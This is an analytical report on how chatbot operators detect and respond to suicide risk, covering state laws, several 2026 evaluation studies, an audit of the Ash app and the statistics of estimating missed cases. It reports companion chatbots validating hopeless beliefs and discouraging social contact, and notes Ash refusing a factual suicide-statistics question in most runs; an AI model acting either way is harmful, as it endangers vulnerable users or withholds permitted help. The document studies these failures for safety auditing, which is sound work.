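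Adam's Law gives companies less reason to alert parents. An operator can meet its duty with a link to 988, while notifying a parent means keeping the conversations for three years and perhaps dealing with a complaint about a false alarm. The link is therefore probably the easiest way to comply, even when a parent could help more.

Companies may also decide that talking about suicide is too risky. Under SB 243, an operator must report its protocols for *prohibiting* chatbot responses about suicidal ideation. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the safest reply is to give a helpline number and then stop responding, the practice Kaveladze and colleagues criticise. As Hanson notes, none of the state laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation, so companies have to guess what regulators will accept.

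An operator can avoid most of the requirements of Adam's Law by identifying and excluding minors. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, while it was facing the families' lawsuits. Excluding minors may protect some teenagers, but others may move to a service with weaker safeguards.

The Raine complaint also gives companies a reason not to monitor chats closely, because it uses OpenAI's own flags as evidence against it. A company that had never scanned its chats would have no such records. New York's law limits this avoidance by requiring reasonable efforts at detection. But Peart and colleagues point out that the California and New York laws cover only *expressions* of suicidal ideation or self-harm, so a company might still avoid looking for distress that emerges indirectly over weeks. Under Adam's Law, the duty to act on an imminent threat likewise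 begins only when the operator "determines" that the threat exists. The *Tarasoff* standard avoids this problem by including dangers that a therapist *should have* recognised.

Hanson suggests clearer safe harbours, which are rules that protect a company from liability if it takes specified steps. A good safe harbour would require the company to measure how many at-risk people its system misses and how many false alarms it raises, and to respond in proportion to the danger. It should not protect a company that ignored its own flags. Lawmakers would also have to keep the conditions up to date, or companies might keep using an outdated detector because it was legally safe.

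## Testing the whole system and estimating what it misses

A safe harbour of the kind Hanson proposes would depend on companies measuring their misses properly. Reporting only the classifier's sensitivity would leave out some misses, because a user whose conversation is correctly flagged may still get no help if the banner fails to load, a reviewer dismisses the flag or the alert goes to an old phone number. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of true cases, reviewers confirm 95% of those, and 90% of the resulting alerts reach the contact in time. The contact would then be alerted in time in only about 81% of true cases.

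A classifier can also miss a case in which the chatbot itself gives the user a helpline number. Testers therefore need to count end-to-end misses, meaning true cases in which no part of the system delivered the intended help. They can look for them in three ways:

| Kind of test | What the testers do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompts | Send the same written messages to each system | Real users write differently |
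| Simulated conversations | Have a language model or a script play the user over many turns | The simulated user may be unrealistic |
| Audit of real conversations | Have clinicians read a sample of what users wrote | True cases are rare, and reading chats intrudes on privacy |

### The banner that appeared in 4 of 14 cases

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used fixed prompts to test the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They described each of seven fictional patients with suicidal thoughts twice, once with symptoms only and once with clinical findings such as blood test results added, which made 14 vignettes. They sent each vignette in 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race and sex, and got 224 replies. A banner linking to the 988 helpline appeared for four of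 the vignettes and never for the other ten.

One patient was a 27-year-old man who had thought of a suicide method. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the prompt described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on how suicidal he was. All 32 replies told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered acceptable. A test of the written advice alone would therefore have missed the banner's failure to appear.

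Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that the banner was more likely to appear for patients in less danger. It appeared for one of the six vignettes in which the patient had thought of a method and for three of the other eight. With so few vignettes, that difference could easily be due to chance. The 16 variants add little evidence, because changing a patient's race or sex rarely changed the result. The evidence that the banner appeared inconsistently is much stronger.

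The study's *Peer Review File* (2026) shows how a small test can mislead. The banner result was first based on a single patient, and test results seemed to simply switch the banner off. After a reviewer asked for more cases, the researchers added five patients and found no such simple rule.

According to Medical Brief, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service and that the company continually updates the model. The first objection is reasonable, since the prompts were tidy clinical summaries that asked for one of four levels of urgency. But continual updates are a reason to repeat the test, because each one could fix the banner or break it again.

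Fixed prompts can also become too easy. Stamatis and colleagues ran four published prompt sets on Ash and several general-purpose models. On two of the sets, every model scored close to 100%, so the results could not show which was safer. Another set suggested that Ash may be too cautious. When asked how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, Ash gave a direct answer in 7% of runs, compared with 100% for GPT-5.

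The 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* concludes that chatbots do well when risk is very high or very low and fail in between. That seems generous, because two of the four studies behind this conclusion found that chatbots underestimated the risk to people in the most danger. The models in those studies are also several generations old.

### Checking the judge

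Clinicians cannot read thousands of test conversations after every update, so many developers use a language model as a judge. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked how closely such a judge agrees with clinicians. They studied VERA-MH, an open-source test in which one language model plays a user and another grades the chatbot's replies.

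Clinicians wrote ten user profiles covering four levels of suicide risk: none, low, high and immediate. Three language models each played every profile with three chatbots, producing 90 conversations. Three clinicians from a team of six rated each conversation on, for example, whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human help.

The clinicians' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.77. The main judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. An LLM judge can therefore apply these rules about as consistently as a clinician.

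The judges did less well on the worst replies. Depending on the model, they caught 77% to 85% of the clinicians' "high potential for harm" ratings, so a company relying on one of them would miss roughly one in five of the most serious faults. The clinicians' ratings were also an imperfect standard. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

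Clinicians found the simulated users' problems mostly realistic but their writing less so, partly because they repeated themselves. Bentley and colleagues had told the models playing the users how openly each one should disclose suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings of openness matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. The test may therefore cover people who only hint at suicidal thoughts less well than intended. It also included no simulated users under 18.

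Spring Health, a mental health company, employed all the researchers and raters, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less. Nobody has shown that a chatbot with a good VERA-MH score does less harm to real users.

### Companion apps and general chatbots

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, released in October 2026, tested the public versions of six products with simulated users, so its results include the effects of the products' own safeguards. Researchers at a Singapore government agency and the research organisation FAR.AI ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The six simulated users ranged from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each was thinking about suicide in half of their conversations and planning it in the other half.

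GPT-5.4 counted harmful behaviours in the replies, such as agreeing with a hopeless belief or discouraging contact with other people. The table shows how many conversations had at least five of these behaviours.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
| --- | --- |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0% to 92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
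| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Recognising the danger did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, which would have made it look fairly safe in a test that scored only detection, but it repeatedly did harm in almost the same share. When users moved from suicidal thoughts to planning, Grok's rate on the table's measure rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10.0%.

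Six experts reviewed the definitions that GPT-5.4 applied, but the study did not check GPT-5.4's labels against human ones. This matters most for the safest products. GPT-5.4 flagged at least one harmful behaviour in 46.7% of Claude Sonnet 5's conversations. If it wrongly flagged 3% of harmless replies, about 46% of conversations with 20 perfect replies would get at least one flag. Errors at that rate are too small to explain the gap between Claude and Character.AI. GPT-5.4 may also flag harmful replies from GPT-5.5 less often, because both models come from the same company.

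### Distress spread over a conversation

Users do not always state a crisis as clearly as these simulated users did. In a study released in November 2026, Peart and colleagues tested what happens when someone mentions problems in passing while asking for help with everyday tasks. They wrote one 21-message conversation and added five remarks suggesting depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as a comment about not sleeping. All five remarks came in the last message in one version and were spread over the conversation in the other.

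Three community mental health support workers helped design the test, and two of them set the minimum acceptable response for each scenario. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models. A language model graded the last reply in each conversation, and its grades closely matched a researcher's on a sample of 80.

| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out |
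| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response in both versions, so most of the models failed to do what the workers considered necessary. But their standard was demanding, and GPT-5.5 still suggested some form of support in 71% of the conversations with spread-out remarks, though usually less firmly than they wanted.

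Grading only the last reply may also exaggerate the gap. A model that offered support after the fourth remark but then simply answered the final question would get no credit. The researchers also used the models without the companies' own apps, which may add safeguards. None of the remarks described an explicit crisis, so the study is better evidence about detecting gradual distress than about detecting acute risk. Still, an audit that searches only for explicit statements will miss people who reveal their distress gradually without stating it outright.

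### The Ash audit

Stamatis and colleagues tested a complete system on 20,000 real conversations, 10,000 drawn at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. An LLM judge read each conversation four times. Two psychologists read the conversations that the judge flagged but Ash's classifier had missed, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September | December | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
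| Judge runs that had to flag a conversation | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, Ash's classifier had caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for clinicians to review | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| True cases the clinicians confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of these, the chat model gave crisis resources in | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| End-to-end misses | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three misses involved self-injury rather than suicidal thoughts. One user made an ambiguous reference to self-harm just before the conversation ended. Another agreed to contact a person they knew, but Ash did not mention a helpline until two conversations later. The third had received crisis resources a week earlier and said afterwards that talking to Ash had made the urge to self-injure go away.

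The audit shows why testing a classifier alone is not enough. The classifier missed at least 15% of true cases (80 of 536). This assumes that all 456 conversations flagged by both the judge and the classifier were true cases. If some were false alarms, the classifier missed a larger share. The chat model made up for nearly all of these misses, so the whole system did far better than the classifier.

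Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three misses among the 800 conversations the judge flagged. That denominator is not very useful because it includes 264 conversations that clinicians found harmless and 456 that they never read. Excluding the harmless ones leaves at most 536 true cases, so the failure rate is at least 0.6%, which is still low.

This part of the audit could find only what the judge flagged. To look for other misses, clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000, without seeing the judge's or classifier's results. They found six true cases, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculated that end-to-end misses probably occur in no more than 0.5% of all conversations.

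Four of the six researchers worked for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund a fifth. The conversations came only from users who had agreed to share data for research, who may differ from other users in how distressed or trusting they are. The study also excluded conversations with fewer than three messages, such as those in which someone wrote once, got a reply and left.

The audit counted a success whenever the user was shown crisis resources, even if they saw the number for 988 and closed the app. It counted the user who said the urge had gone away as a failure because that user was not shown any. The rule is reasonable for an audit because reviewers can apply it consistently, but it does not measure whether anyone was safer.

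### The rule of three

The 0.5% figure comes from the rule of three, which estimates how common something could be when a random sample contains no examples of it. If a share *p* of conversations are misses, the chance of finding none in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%. For small values of *p*, that is about 3/*n*:

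- For 600 conversations with no misses, the bound is 3/600, or 0.5%.
- For a bound of 0.1%, the sample must be 3/0.001, or about 3,000 conversations.

If the reviewers find one miss among 3,000 conversations, the bound rises to about 0.16%, and they would need to review roughly 4,700 in total, without finding another miss, to bring it back to 0.1%. The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent and that reviewers notice every miss. If they notice only half, the true bound is twice as high.

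The bound is easy to misread because it is a share of all conversations, most of which involve no risk. In the Ash sample, 1% of conversations were true cases. A system that missed half of those cases would miss only 0.5% of all conversations, so a bound of 0.5% does not rule out a system that fails half the users at risk. Ash's success in all six true cases is slightly more informative, but if it failed 39% of users at risk, it would still have a 5% chance of six successes in a row.

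To show that a system fails fewer than 1% of users at risk, an audit needs about 300 true cases and no misses among them. The number of random conversations this takes depends on the base rate:

| What the audit would show, if it found no misses | Share of conversations with risk | Random conversations needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses in under 0.1% of all conversations | Any | 3,000 |
| Fewer than 10% of at-risk conversations missed | 1% | 3,000 |
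| Fewer than 1% of at-risk conversations missed | 1% | 30,000 |
| Fewer than 1% of at-risk conversations missed | 0.15% | 200,000 |

If only 0.15% of conversations involved risk, the system could miss two thirds of them and stay within a bound of 0.1% of all conversations. A company that reports only the 0.1% could make a poor system sound excellent.

### A working audit plan

A large random sample is therefore necessary but inefficient. In the earlier example of a service with a million weekly users, the detector missed 75 people among the nearly 989,000 it did not flag. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged users would have only about a 20% chance of including any of those 75.

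A second model could rank the unflagged users by risk. Suppose the 10,000 highest-ranked users included 50 of the 75 people the detector missed. Reviewing 3,000 of those users at random would find about 15 of those 50 people. Ranking helps find examples to learn from, while a random sample of all unflagged users can also include people whom both models missed.

A company could combine them in a regular audit:

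1. **Define a miss in advance.** For each risk level, write down what help the user should get and how soon. A banner may be enough for passive thoughts but not for an attempt in progress.
2. **Sample unflagged conversations.** Read about 3,000 at random and a separate group that a different model ranks as risky. Report the results separately, because the ranked group will contain far more misses.
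3. **Blind the reviewers.** Mix in some flagged conversations and hide all scores, banners and alerts. Have two people read each conversation, and include some known cases to measure how many the reviewers overlook.
4. **Follow each true case to the end.** After the reviewers have judged the risk, check the logs to see whether the banner appeared, the reviewer acted and the alert arrived. Record the delay as well as the result.
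5. **Count false alerts and complaints.** Review a random sample of alerts and ask the people who received them whether they were useful. Track how many users complain, remove their contact or unlink their account after an alert.
6. **Re-test after each change.** Run the same fixed prompts and simulated conversations before releasing a new model, classifier, prompt or threshold, then take a new sample of real conversations. An earlier sample with no misses says little about a system that has since changed.
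7. **Publish the counts.** Give the number of conversations read, true cases found and misses, and let an outside group repeat part of the work.

At five minutes per conversation, two people who each read 3,000 conversations would need 500 hours in total. That is a small expense for a large company, though perhaps not for a new one. Privacy is the bigger problem, because nearly all of the conversations would come from people who were not at risk. Asking users for permission would help, but the sample would then leave out people who refuse, as the Ash audit did.

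Complaints are useful but one-sided, because someone who gets an unnecessary police visit may well complain, while someone the system overlooked may not know it was supposed to help. A company that adjusted its threshold only in response to complaints would probably miss more people.

### Why nobody counts attempts and deaths

None of these tests measured whether fewer people attempted suicide or died. Health services can sometimes compare their judgements with what happened later, because they know who their patients are. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact.

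A chatbot company usually cannot make that comparison. When a user stops writing, they may have recovered, changed chatbots or died. Death records do not list chatbot accounts, and many people who attempt suicide never go to hospital. To find out what happened, the company would have to identify users and link their chats to medical records, which many people would rightly refuse.

Even with perfect records, a study would have to be very large. If flagged users had the same risk as the high-risk outpatients in the health-record study described earlier, 5.4% would attempt suicide and 0.26% would die by suicide within 90 days. A trial would then need about 6,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in attempts, and about 135,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths.

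The trial would also need a fair comparison. If a company compared flagged users who received an alert with those who did not, the alerted group would probably have more attempts, because reviewers send alerts in the most serious cases. Random assignment would solve this, but withholding help from people in apparent danger would be unethical. A company could instead compare two reasonable responses, such as a helpline number and an offer to connect the user with a counsellor.

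Companies also have legal reasons to avoid such studies. A finding that one response led to more suicide attempts could become evidence in a lawsuit, as OpenAI's own flags have in the Raine case.

A company could still ask consenting users a few days later whether they had reached a person, whether the response had helped and whether they had hurt themselves. People who had died or were still in crisis would be the least likely to answer, so the survey would make outcomes look better than they were. But if the company randomly assigned users to different responses and tracked who failed to reply in each group, it could at least learn which response led more people to human help.
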